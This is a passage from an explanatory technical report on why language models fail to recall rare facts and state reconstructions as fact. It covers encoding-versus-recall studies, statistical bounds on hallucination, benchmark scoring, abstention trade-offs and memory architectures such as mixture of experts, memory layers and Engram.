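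The researchers then compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model directly recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, it would still have directly recalled only 63% of them. On these definitions, differences in recall account for nearly all of the gap, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly in the weights but hard to recall.

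### Reversed questions

Reversed questions are the clearest case of a model failing to recall facts it has stored. Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B, a failure they called the reversal curse. The problem is now milder but persists. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order.

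In the matrix memory, a strong trace can be useless in reverse. Given the answer u as the cue, the memory returns u (e·u), which is close to zero for unrelated vectors, however often training has strengthened the trace. Answering the reversed question requires a second trace that leads from u to e. Large models probably have such traces for many well-known facts, because people write about those facts in both orders.

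When the models could choose from a list of options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models associate the two items in both directions. But the list also makes the task easier, because a model that sees Oasis among the options can recall the Boardwalk from it in the usual direction and match that to the question.

Rewording a question mattered much less than reversing its direction. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons. Pan and colleagues found almost no difference between questions that named the subject and those that described it.

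### Reasoning before answering

When models trained to write out intermediate reasoning did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of those not encoded. The questions don't require a chain of deductions, so reasoning must help in some other way. Answers to the same question also became more consistent, so reasoning didn't just produce more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Zorik Gekhman and colleagues propose that the extra text gives the model more computation and lets it bring up related facts first. Those facts could then act as additional cues, much like a passage of source text.

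Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rarely viewed pages and 11.3 for popular ones. But it fixed a smaller share of the original failures for rare pages (20.1 of 36.7 points, or 55%) than for popular ones (11.3 of 15.4 points, or 73%). For GPT-5, it fixed about the same share of failures on direct questions (70%) as on reversed ones (73%). Reasoning therefore seems to make up for a reversed question more fully than for a rare fact, which would make sense if many rare facts also have weak traces.

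Reasoning helps even less with the most obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. The benefit was greatest in the third and fourth tiers of obscurity and vanished in the seventh, as we would expect if the models had stored almost nothing about those facts.

### How much a passage helps

The passage in the encoding test is a much stronger cue than a question. In the matrix memory, the right answer's score is the strength of its trace times the overlap between the current cue and the stored one. Suppose the original passage overlaps completely with the stored cue, and the best wrong answer always scores 1.5. Two very different facts can then produce the same test results:

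| | Weak trace | Poor route |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the trace | 2 | 10 |
| Overlap between question and stored cue | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score when given the passage | 2 | 10 |
| Score when given the question | 1 | 1 |

Both facts count as encoded but not recalled. The first has a weak trace that wins out over competing traces only when the cue is nearly perfect, while the second has a strong trace that the question barely activates. Calderon and colleagues are right that the model has stored both facts, but their test can't show that rare facts are stored as well as popular ones.

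Calderon and colleagues chose values that a reader couldn't easily guess from the passages, and the smallest Gemma 3 model failed on 85% of the facts even with the same passages. A stronger model may still guess better from the same clues. Testing it on passages about events after its training ended would show how often it guesses correctly.

The pass marks also widen the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has an 89% chance of passing each task about a rare fact, with or without the passage, and the outcomes are independent. It would pass at least one of two tasks, as encoding requires, 99% of the time, but all four, as recall requires, only 63% of the time. For a popular fact with a 96% chance on each task, the figures would be 99.8% and 85%. These recall rates are very close to Gemini 3 Pro's, even though the passage makes no difference in this example. But a model that fails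 one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, so the pass marks can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 still missed 17% of its encoded facts when only the direct questions counted.

Rarely viewed Wikipedia pages do not represent the rarest knowledge. Developers often include Wikipedia in the training text several times, as Pan and colleagues note, so a fact on an obscure page may get more exposures than its page views suggest. Calderon and colleagues also used web searches to check that each question had a single clear answer, and discarded more than half of their 5,000 candidate facts in the process, which probably favoured well-documented ones. They caution that their findings may not apply outside Wikipedia. The 94.5% encoding rate for these pages is weak evidence about whether models encode a fact such as a doctorate mentioned only on someone's personal website.

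### Right answers inside the model

Researchers can also look for the right answer in a model's activations while it gives a wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) did this with 500 PopQA questions and eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In each of the middle layers, the researchers scored the vocabulary as Geva and colleagues had, but at the last token of the prompt. They took the highest score that the right answer's first token reached in these layers and compared it with the highest scores of up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions about the same relation.

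When a model put the wrong token first, the right one still beat all eight decoys in 23–42% of cases, compared with 11% expected by chance. A second decoding method gave 33–43%, and a third, a decoder trained to pick out right answers, gave 27–31%. A control decoder trained on random labels picked the right answer in 10–15% of cases, 14–21 percentage points less often than the properly trained one.

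In these small models, most failures therefore showed no sign of the right answer. Where there was a sign, it may have come from a cue such as the person's name rather than a trace of the fact itself. A Danish name like Kirsten Holm can favour Danish cities over decoys from elsewhere.

Ruscio and Thompson also changed the scores at the last layer to see why the right answer didn't rank first. When they lowered the wrong answer's score to the level competing answers usually have when the model is correct, the right token ranked first in only 3–8% of failures. When they raised the right answer's score to the level typical of correct responses, it ranked first in 83–92%. This means the right answer's score was usually too low. But the method works only if the researchers already know the answer, and they could make almost any word rank first by raising its score far enough. It also corrects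 only the first token, and just 31–38% of the complete answers were right.

Stronger evidence for a poor route comes from questions that a model answers correctly in one prompt format but not in another. The weights, and any trace in them, are the same for both formats. Ruscio and Thompson found 18–45 such pairs per model and copied the last token's activations from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network. This made the right token win in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the activations came from a different question. The format therefore affects how much support the right answer gets before the last quarter of the network. But a weak trace could also produce this pattern if the right answer's score is so close to a wrong answer's that changing the format changes which is higher.

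### Telling a weak trace from a poor route

The two facts in the table above would respond differently to damage and to practice. If damage to the weights halves both traces, the first fact's score with its passage falls from 2 to 1, below the rival's 1.5, while the second's falls from 10 to 5 and stays above it. Suppose instead that the undamaged model practises answering the same kind of question about other people, which raises the overlap between such questions and the stored cues to 0.5. The second fact's score with the question rises from 1 to 5, but the first fact's stays at 1. Practice that never mentions the tested people can't give their facts any new exposures, so any improvement would have to come from a better match between the questions and the stored cues.

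To run this test on a language model, researchers could mix invented facts into ordinary training text, with each fact appearing between one and a thousand times, and keep a matching set out of training. They would select the facts that the model can complete when given the original passage but can't recall when asked a question. They would then add increasing amounts of random noise to one copy of the model and train another copy on questions about other people. At each stage, they would record the probability of the right answer, which is more informative than recording only whether the model answered correctly. They would use the facts kept out of training to estimate how much of any improvement comes from better guessing.

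If rare facts are weakly stored, the noise should erase them sooner than frequent facts, even when the model has the whole passage, and the practice should help little. If they are strongly stored but hard to reach, they should survive the noise about as well as frequent facts, and the practice should make many of them recallable.

Part of this test is already possible with open models such as Gemma 3. Researchers could take the facts that Calderon and colleagues found to be encoded and shorten the passages from 100 words to 50, 25 and 10. If rare facts are stored as strongly as popular ones, the probability of the right answer should be about as high for both with the full passage. If rare facts are stored more weakly, their probability should be lower even with the full passage, and the model should fail to recall them while the passages are still fairly long.

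## Why the model states a reconstruction as fact

A model that can't recall a fact could say "I don't know" as easily as it gives a city or a date. Yet DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai when the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. Part of the reason lies in pretraining, before post-training has taught the model to answer questions.

### What training text teaches about not knowing

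Suppose that 99% of passages about birthdays give a date and 1% give "I don't know" instead. A base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, minimises its loss by matching those proportions. For a person it has stored nothing about, it spreads 99% of the probability over 365 dates, about 0.27% each, and leaves 1% for "I don't know". Its average loss is then 5.9. If it instead gave "I don't know" a probability of 90%, the loss would rise to 8.1, because the text nearly always continues with a date.

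In this example, "I don't know" is more probable than any single date. But the model writes one token at a time, and if the month comes first, each month has a probability of about 8%, which is higher than the probability of starting "I don't know". So even a model that always picks the most probable token starts with a month and then has to finish the date.

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on such errors from singletons. Their singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, N. It estimates how often a new question will concern something the data never covered. If each example is an independent draw and a fact has probability p of being drawn, the fact appears exactly once with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all facts and dividing by N gives

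expected singleton rate = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

The probability that the next draw is a fact not yet seen is, on average,

expected unseen probability = Σ p(1 − p)^N

The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for any rare fact. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Take 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of which are the only statement of that person's birthday. About 20% of further birthday questions, drawn in the same way, will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A model that guesses a date for them is wrong 364 times in 365, so its overall error rate is about 20%. The guaranteed minimum is slightly lower:

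error ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This gives 18% − δ for 100 million statements and 7.7% − δ for one million. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the probability the model gives to the answers it treats as likely and how often those answers occur in real text. If the two differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss, so pretraining tends to make δ small.

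The errors in this argument are on unseen facts, and the number of singletons indicates how many of those there are. A model could therefore recall every singleton perfectly and still make these errors. If it also fails to recall the singletons, as the evidence on weak traces suggests it often will, it makes more errors than the bound requires.

The rate is also a share of statements, not of facts. In the invented corpus near the start of this report, singletons were 80% of the facts but 3.2% of the mentions, so the bound would be about 3%. This bound applies if people ask about each subject as often as the training text mentions it. People who ask mostly about obscure subjects will see far more errors.

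### Assumptions and tests

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each answer has only one wording, and that questions come up as often as they did in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the first two assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that correct answers are random and independent of one another, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for most facts.

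*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes a similar assumption in the original version of the argument, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If the unseen statements a model produces have an average probability γ of being true, it produces γ/(1 − γ) new truths for every falsehood. That is one truth for every 364 falsehoods when the model guesses birthdays, and one for every falsehood when it makes well-founded conjectures with γ = 1/2. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more singletons made more correct new proposals. A model that refused to state anything it hadn't read would therefore lose useful inferences too, such as the guess that Kirsten Holm was born in Denmark.

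Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and errors on 20,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They repeated some records more than others, drew 5,000 for training, and fitted a simple model that chooses each item based on the one before it. When the repetition counts followed a power law, false records rose from about 0% to 45% of the output as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 80%. When the counts followed a bell curve, the singleton rate stayed between about 70% and 90% and was only weakly related to errors.

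Counting some training records twice made the model less calibrated and cut its errors by up to half. Both effects fit the theory, but the model had no way to abstain, and it made errors by joining pieces of different records. Miao and Kearns also found that errors rose with the singleton rate when they gave Gemini invented statements in its prompt. That experiment tests the statistical relationship but not recall from weights.

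If calibration forces a model to make errors, a developer might hope to avoid them by giving it up. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, therefore separate the question of whether errors must occur from how often they do. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. At a rate of zero, the model only repeats true text and makes no errors. At any higher rate, calibrated or not, it almost certainly makes some. With probability at least 1 − c,

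error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(cU))

where U is the number of unseen statements, K is the largest possible number of true statements, and c is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Suppose K is 1,000, U is a million, and the model has no basis for telling which unseen statements are true. If new statements make up 10% of its output, the chance that it produces any falsehoods is at least 99.9%, and with probability at least 90% they make up at least 9.9% of the output. Collecting more text doesn't remove these errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

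Errors are still avoidable in a finished assistant. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text but would never be wrong. A neural network that imitates this program has to store which questions are on the list.

### Too little memory to recognise a falsehood

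Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, assume that training covers every true fact, so a perfect memory would accept the statements it has seen and reject all others. They show that this takes more memory than one might expect, and work out which mistakes a memory should make if it is too small.

A Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, is a simple memory of this kind. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a statement, a program uses fixed formulas to turn its text into a few positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To check a statement, it computes the positions again and accepts the statement if all their bits are 1. Here is an invented example with three positions per statement:

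| Statement | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anna was born in Lisbon | 2, 5, 11 | stored |
| Boris was born in Oslo | 3, 5, 8 | stored |
| Clara was born in Oslo | 5, 7, 11 | rejected, because bit 7 is 0 |
| Boris was born in Lisbon | 2, 3, 8 | accepted, though false |

The filter never rejects a statement it has stored, but it accepts a false one if stored statements happen to have set all its bits. With ten bits of memory per stored statement and seven bit positions checked for each statement, it accepts about 0.8% of false statements.

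Guo and Li proved how little memory any such system can use when true statements are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones. If it forgets a share f of the facts and accepts a share q of the false statements, the minimum number of bits per fact is

(1 − f) log₂[(1 − f)/q] + f log₂[f/(1 − q)]

| Facts forgotten | False statements accepted | Bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5 |
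| 50% | 1% | 2.3 |
| 0% | 1 in a million | 19.9 |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 9.0 |

Forgetting facts saves memory, but it can't eliminate false acceptances unless the model forgets every fact. The memory needed to reject every false statement grows without limit as the number of plausible statements grows.

If a memory accepts 1% of false statements, then for a person it has no information about, it accepts on average between three and four of the 365 possible birthdays. The chance that it rejects all 365 is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 3%, so a model that searched for an acceptable date would find one for 97% of such strangers and would answer "I don't know" only for the rest. To cut the 97% to 1%, the memory needs about log₂(365/0.01) = 15.2 bits per fact. Storing a birthday takes 8.5 of those bits, and the other 6.6 or so are needed to recognise that a person is a stranger.

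The theorem also covers memories that return a degree of confidence. Under a logarithmic loss, like the one used in training, the best solution gives the same high score to every fact and to a share q = 2^(−bits per fact) of the false statements, and zero to the rest. Five bits per fact can therefore rule out all but 1/32 of the false statements. The memory has no information left to separate the remaining ones from the facts, so no confidence threshold can remove them without also removing the facts.

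The shared score depends on the proportion of true to false statements in training. If the two are equally common, the best score in this example is 1/(1 + 1/32), or 97%. If false statements are a thousand times as common, it is 3%. Confident errors therefore occur only when a good share of the training statements are true, as is normally the case for a language model.

Guo and Li trained tiny transformers to tell 15,145 random strings of letters, which served as facts, from all other strings. The networks scored some false strings as high as the facts, and they used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When training put more weight on accepting facts, the networks also accepted more false strings. With less weight on accepting facts, the scores spread out instead of forming the two sharp groups the theorem predicts.

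The researchers also trained adapters for Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random identification numbers or real ISBNs. The adapters used 14–22% more information than the minimum, and the model's earlier training didn't noticeably improve the trade-off.

All these networks judged complete statements instead of writing answers, so the experiments don't directly measure how often a chatbot invents a birthday. They do add to the bound on coverage and compression described earlier, which limits how many answers a small memory can get right but doesn't predict high confidence in wrong answers.

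### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when its best answer is doubtful, but the usual tests penalise abstaining. In the four-city example, the model gave its best guess a probability of 34%. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing averages 0.34 and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, guessing averages 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32, so abstaining, which still scores 0, is better.

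Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses with a 34% chance of being right:

| Scoring | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | 60 | 73.6 |
| Wrong answers cost 1 point | 60 | 47.2 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may still score that response below a fair answer that contains errors, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train models that guess.

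"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state how confident the model must be before answering, for example 75%. A wrong answer would then lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. For 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). The paper recommends adding this rule to existing benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

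The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how many errors in current models come from scoring. Measuring that would require training the same model under both rules. Better scoring helps only if the model has some internal indication of whether its answer is likely to be right.

### Familiar names

In the matrix memory, the obvious sign of whether a fact was stored is the highest score. In the earlier example with equally strong facts, right answers score about 1 and the best wrong ones about 0.4, so a rule that abstains below 0.7 would reject most queries about facts that were never stored. But when a tenth of the facts are ten times as strong, the best wrong answer scores about 1.5, and any threshold that rejects most of those queries also rejects the rare facts.

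Language models also seem to have signals for whether a name is familiar. Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google's Gemma 2 models have internal directions that respond to known or unknown people, places and works. Artificially strengthening these signals could make a model refuse questions about a known subject or invent details about an unknown one.

Anthropic's 2025 study of the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku described a group of features that leads the model to decline questions. These features are active by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a suitable title.

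Familiarity with a subject is a poor guide to whether a model can recall a rare fact about it, because familiarity can grow with every mention of the subject, while recall depends mainly on statements of the fact itself. If a scientist's name appears 500 times in the training data but their birthplace appears only once, the model could be familiar enough with the scientist to answer instead of refusing, even though it has stored almost nothing about the birthplace.

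### Questions about things that don't exist

Testing a model on invented subjects ensures that it has no stored facts about them to recall. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 such subjects from pieces of real ones. For example, they replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the made-up word "entermolecule", and combined parts of event names into "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no exact match in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens.

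Some questions asked whether the subject exists, and others took its existence for granted. The table gives the percentage of questions about invented terms that models answered without abstaining:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
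| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

GPT-OSS rarely claimed that an invented term existed, yet it supplied a place for 73% of them when the question assumed they had one. The model therefore had, in some form, the information that would justify a refusal, but the wording of the question determined whether that information affected the answer. Raising the reasoning setting to medium reduced the error rate to 44%.

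Larger models didn't reliably do better. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice the share for the 8B model, possibly because a larger model has more material to build an explanation from.

Jung and Gonen count every answer other than an abstention as a hallucination, which is strict for questions about meaning. A reader could reasonably guess what "levamisole dermatitis" would be from its parts, but they would count the same guess from a model as a hallucination. Such guesses are less reasonable for questions about dates and places.

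Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate for invented subjects correlated strongly (0.755) with the rate for real subjects that appeared at most 15 times in the corpus, and much more weakly (0.322) with the rate for common subjects. These models, all from 2025 or earlier, responded to rare subjects much as they did to invented ones, so some of the questions they declined to answer had real answers.

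### Training models to abstain

Models differ widely in how often they answer questions about invented subjects, which shows that the architecture doesn't fix this tendency. In the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B answered 7.3% of such questions and Gemma 3 12B answered 73.3%. Further training can shift the rate considerably in either direction. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, answered 47% of questions about invented medical terms, while the general model answered 90%. In a legal version of Mistral 7B, specialised training raised the rate from 64% to 90%.

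Abstaining more often also means withholding some correct answers. Suppose a model's confidence is accurate, and 100 questions about obscure facts include 40 on which it is 90% confident, 30 at 50% and 30 at 10%:

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Answer above 30% confidence | 51 | 19 | 30 |
| Answer above 75% confidence | 36 | 4 | 60 |

The first threshold avoids 27 errors and loses only three right answers. Raising it to 75% avoids 15 more errors but loses 15 more right answers. Guo and Li's theorem implies that this kind of trade-off remains no matter how a developer chooses the threshold, unless the model uses more memory to store the facts.

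Real models show the same tradeoff. Three of the models that abstained most on invented subjects, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Bojie Li attributes the fall in Claude Opus's estimated size, described earlier, to more frequent refusals. That fall corresponds to a drop of about 12 percentage points in accuracy on Li's scale, but the scores don't measure how many false answers the refusals prevented.

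A model can decline to answer and still include a reconstruction in its response. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had declined to answer, and found that 23 also contained specific claims about related subjects. They checked those claims and found false information in 11 of the 64 responses.

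## Ways to make recall exact, and what they cost

Developers can leave a rare fact in the shared weights and train on it more often, or they can keep its text outside the network and have the system look it up when someone asks. A middle option is a network that divides its weights into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Facts interfere less when they share less storage, but each design requires extra computation, storage or engineering work.

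### More exposures

The simplest remedy is to make the fact less rare, by repeating the text that states it or having a language model rewrite that text in many forms. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. They took the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 questions about obscure facts from the SimpleQA benchmark, and trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps on each version of the articles.

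| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7% |
| The articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

In Active Reading, the model first reads an article and proposes ways to study it, such as drawing up a timeline, quizzing itself or relating a new fact to a familiar one. It then carries out each proposal separately, and the results become training text. The 66% score comes from a version that specified what kind of test to prepare for. Without that hint, the score was 63%.

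Lin and colleagues think the method scores higher because its texts are more varied. Coverage of the test answers doesn't explain the result, since the generated questions covered slightly more of them. In the matrix memory, varied wording would give a fact more cues, so a new question is more likely to overlap with one of them. The method could therefore be making facts easier to cue as well as strengthening their traces, and these scores can't separate the two effects.

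Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words, more than a million for every test question. Adding more text may also stop helping. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) tested existing methods by training an 8B model on rewritten documents from a reading-comprehension benchmark. The methods included EntiGraph (proposed by Zitong Yang and colleagues in 2024 under the name synthetic continued pretraining) and Active Reading. Their gains levelled off as the text grew towards 700 million tokens, even when a stronger model did the rewriting. Lin and colleagues saw Active Reading improve up to 4 billion words, but with different documents.

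Extra exposures don't remove the competition between facts. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of their weaker models named Geoffrey Hinton, who won in a different year according to the source article. They restored the accuracy by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary text. The higher rate damaged older knowledge. The ordinary text repaired that damage and also improved recall of the new facts, for reasons Lin and colleagues don't yet understand. In the largest of these runs, the original articles took up 5,000 of the 200,000 steps.

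They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which took 8 trillion tokens of training, half of it generated text. The resulting 8B model answered 23.5% of SimpleQA correctly, up from 7.3% and close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but still far below the earlier 66%. Those last two scores, 23.5% and 66%, aren't directly comparable, because the full benchmark includes questions from outside Wikipedia, but this run also gave no extra weight to the articles behind the questions. Extra weight makes chosen facts more common relative to the rest, so developers can't give it to every fact at once.

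### Dividing the weights among experts

The models with many expert subnetworks mentioned earlier are called mixture-of-experts models. Each expert is a feed-forward network, and a small router in each layer selects a few experts for each token. An ordinary, or "dense", transformer has one feed-forward network per layer and uses it for every token.

Suppose the 10,000 facts from the earlier example are split evenly among ten matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, and a router always sends a given cue to the same matrix. Each matrix holds 1,000 facts, so the noise in a score falls from 0.1 to √1,000/1,000, or about 0.03. A single matrix with the same 10 million weights would measure about 3,162 × 3,162, and its noise would be √10,000/3,162, which is also about 0.03. The divided memory recalls no better than the large matrix, but it takes a tenth of the arithmetic for each cue.

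*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for one-layer transformers memorising random labels for n sequences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a dense model uses about n weights for every token. A mixture with a well-chosen number of experts also needs about n weights in total, but uses only about √(nm) of them per token, where m is the length of the token's vector. For a billion sequences and m = 1,000, that is about a million weights per token instead of a billion. Jelassi and colleagues also trained language models on real text, and the mixtures roughly matched dense models of the same total size on questions about the world but did worse on common sense and mathematics.

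Reasoning benefits less from added experts because it depends on the computation for each token. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer network whose vectors are too short cannot work out whether two points in a graph are connected through a third, however many experts it has. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. When the number of active experts was fixed, increasing the total kept improving answers to the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but performance on school mathematics problems improved up to a point and then got worse. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answer time removed this difference.

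Neither group sorted its trivia questions by how often the training text states the answers, so the results don't show that experts help with rare facts in particular. The earlier finding that scores on obscure questions follow a model's total number of parameters suggests that they do. The drawback is that the hardware has to keep all the experts loaded, because the model may use any of them for the next token.

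### Looking up slots in a table

Memory layers divide storage much more finely. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a table with very many slots, and each input reads and updates only a few of them. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) enlarged such tables to 128 billion parameters.

The network learns a key and a value for each slot during training. The layer turns the token's vector into a query, scores the query against the keys by dot product and keeps the k slots with the highest scores. It converts those scores into weights that add up to 1 and returns the weighted sum of the k values. A feed-forward layer calculates a similar sum, but over all its units.

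Scoring a million keys for every token would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves. It keeps two lists of 1,024 half-keys each, and pairing every half-key in one list with every half-key in the other gives the keys for 1,048,576 slots. The layer also splits the query in two and scores each half against one of the lists. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-key scores, so a slot can be among the best k only if each of its half-keys is among the best k in its own list. The layer therefore scores 2,048 half-keys and then compares only the pairings of the best k from each list.

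In an invented example with k = 2, the best two half-keys score 3 and 1 in the first list, and 2 and 1.5 in the second. The four pairings score 5, 4.5, 3 and 2.5. The layer keeps the top two, gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and outputs the weighted sum of their values.

A memory layer still outputs a mixture, so it can blend several facts, which a database never does. But a training step changes only the slots it selects, so a frequent fact can disturb a rare one in the table only if their queries select some of the same slots.

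Berges and colleagues put tables of different sizes into a model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it on a trillion tokens. The table below shows accuracy on Natural Questions (real search queries) and a partial-credit score on TriviaQA.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
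| Memory, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory, 64 million slots | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, dense | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The largest memory model came close to Llama 2 on trivia with a tenth of the training computation, but it needed twenty times as many parameters. The mixture of experts did no better than the dense model on TriviaQA at this size, although similar mixtures helped smaller models.

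A memory layer does little arithmetic, so its speed depends on how fast the chip can fetch slots. Berges and colleagues wrote their own low-level code to make fetching faster, and say that large-scale use would still take substantial engineering. Memory layers also can't replace all the feed-forward layers. Performance was best with about three memory layers and fell when more feed-forward layers were replaced.

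### Addresses from words

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which calculates where to look from the words themselves instead of learning keys. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. It puts each sequence through eight fixed formulas, each of which gives a row number in a separate table, and joins all the rows into one vector. A gate compares this vector with the token's current vector, which already reflects the wider context, and multiplies the retrieved information by a number between 0 and 1. Engram then smooths the result slightly over neighbouring positions and adds it to the token's vector. In the published examples, the gate's number rises at the end of familiar phrases such as "Princess of Wales".

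Different sequences often share a row but almost never share all eight. If each table has a million rows and the text contains ten million different sequences, ten sequences share each row on average. The chance that two given sequences share all eight rows is about 1 in 10⁴⁸. Engram's tables are therefore also a distributed representation, but a very sparse one.

Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, a theory from 1988, works on a similar principle. In a typical example, the memory has a million locations and writes each item to the thousand or so whose addresses are closest to the item's own. Two unrelated items share about one location. To recall one bit of an item, the memory adds up what the item's thousand locations hold. The item itself contributes 1,000 to the sum, and 10,000 other items add noise of about 140, so the sum nearly always gives the right value. Similar addresses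 share many locations, so a slightly wrong cue still works. Engram doesn't have this tolerance, because a misspelt name leads to unrelated rows.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 27 billion parameters and the same computation per token. One had 72 selectable experts in each layer, and the other had 55 plus a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. The memory raised accuracy on PopQA, the benchmark of obscure subjects, only from 19.2% to 19.4%. It raised accuracy from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 50.9% to 55.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Enlarging the memory to 18.5 billion parameters raised PopQA accuracy to 21.2%.

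The gain on PopQA may be small because the table returns the same rows for a name whether the question concerns a birthplace or a profession, and because the rows for a rare name are still trained on only a few examples. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the early layers no longer having to assemble names from tokens. They found that layer 5 of the Engram model resembled roughly layer 12 of the comparison model.

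When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory table in a trained model, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual benchmarks and 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. But a model that had learned to rely on the table to recognise names would also do badly on the factual benchmarks without it, even if the facts were stored elsewhere in its weights.

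Engram slows generation very little. The system can compute the row numbers as soon as it has the text, so it can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory in advance. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed generation by less than 3%. Performance suffers when the table takes too many parameters from the experts. The model did best when the table held 20–25% of the parameters left idle at each token, and at around 60% it was no better than a pure mixture of experts.

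### Addresses from topics

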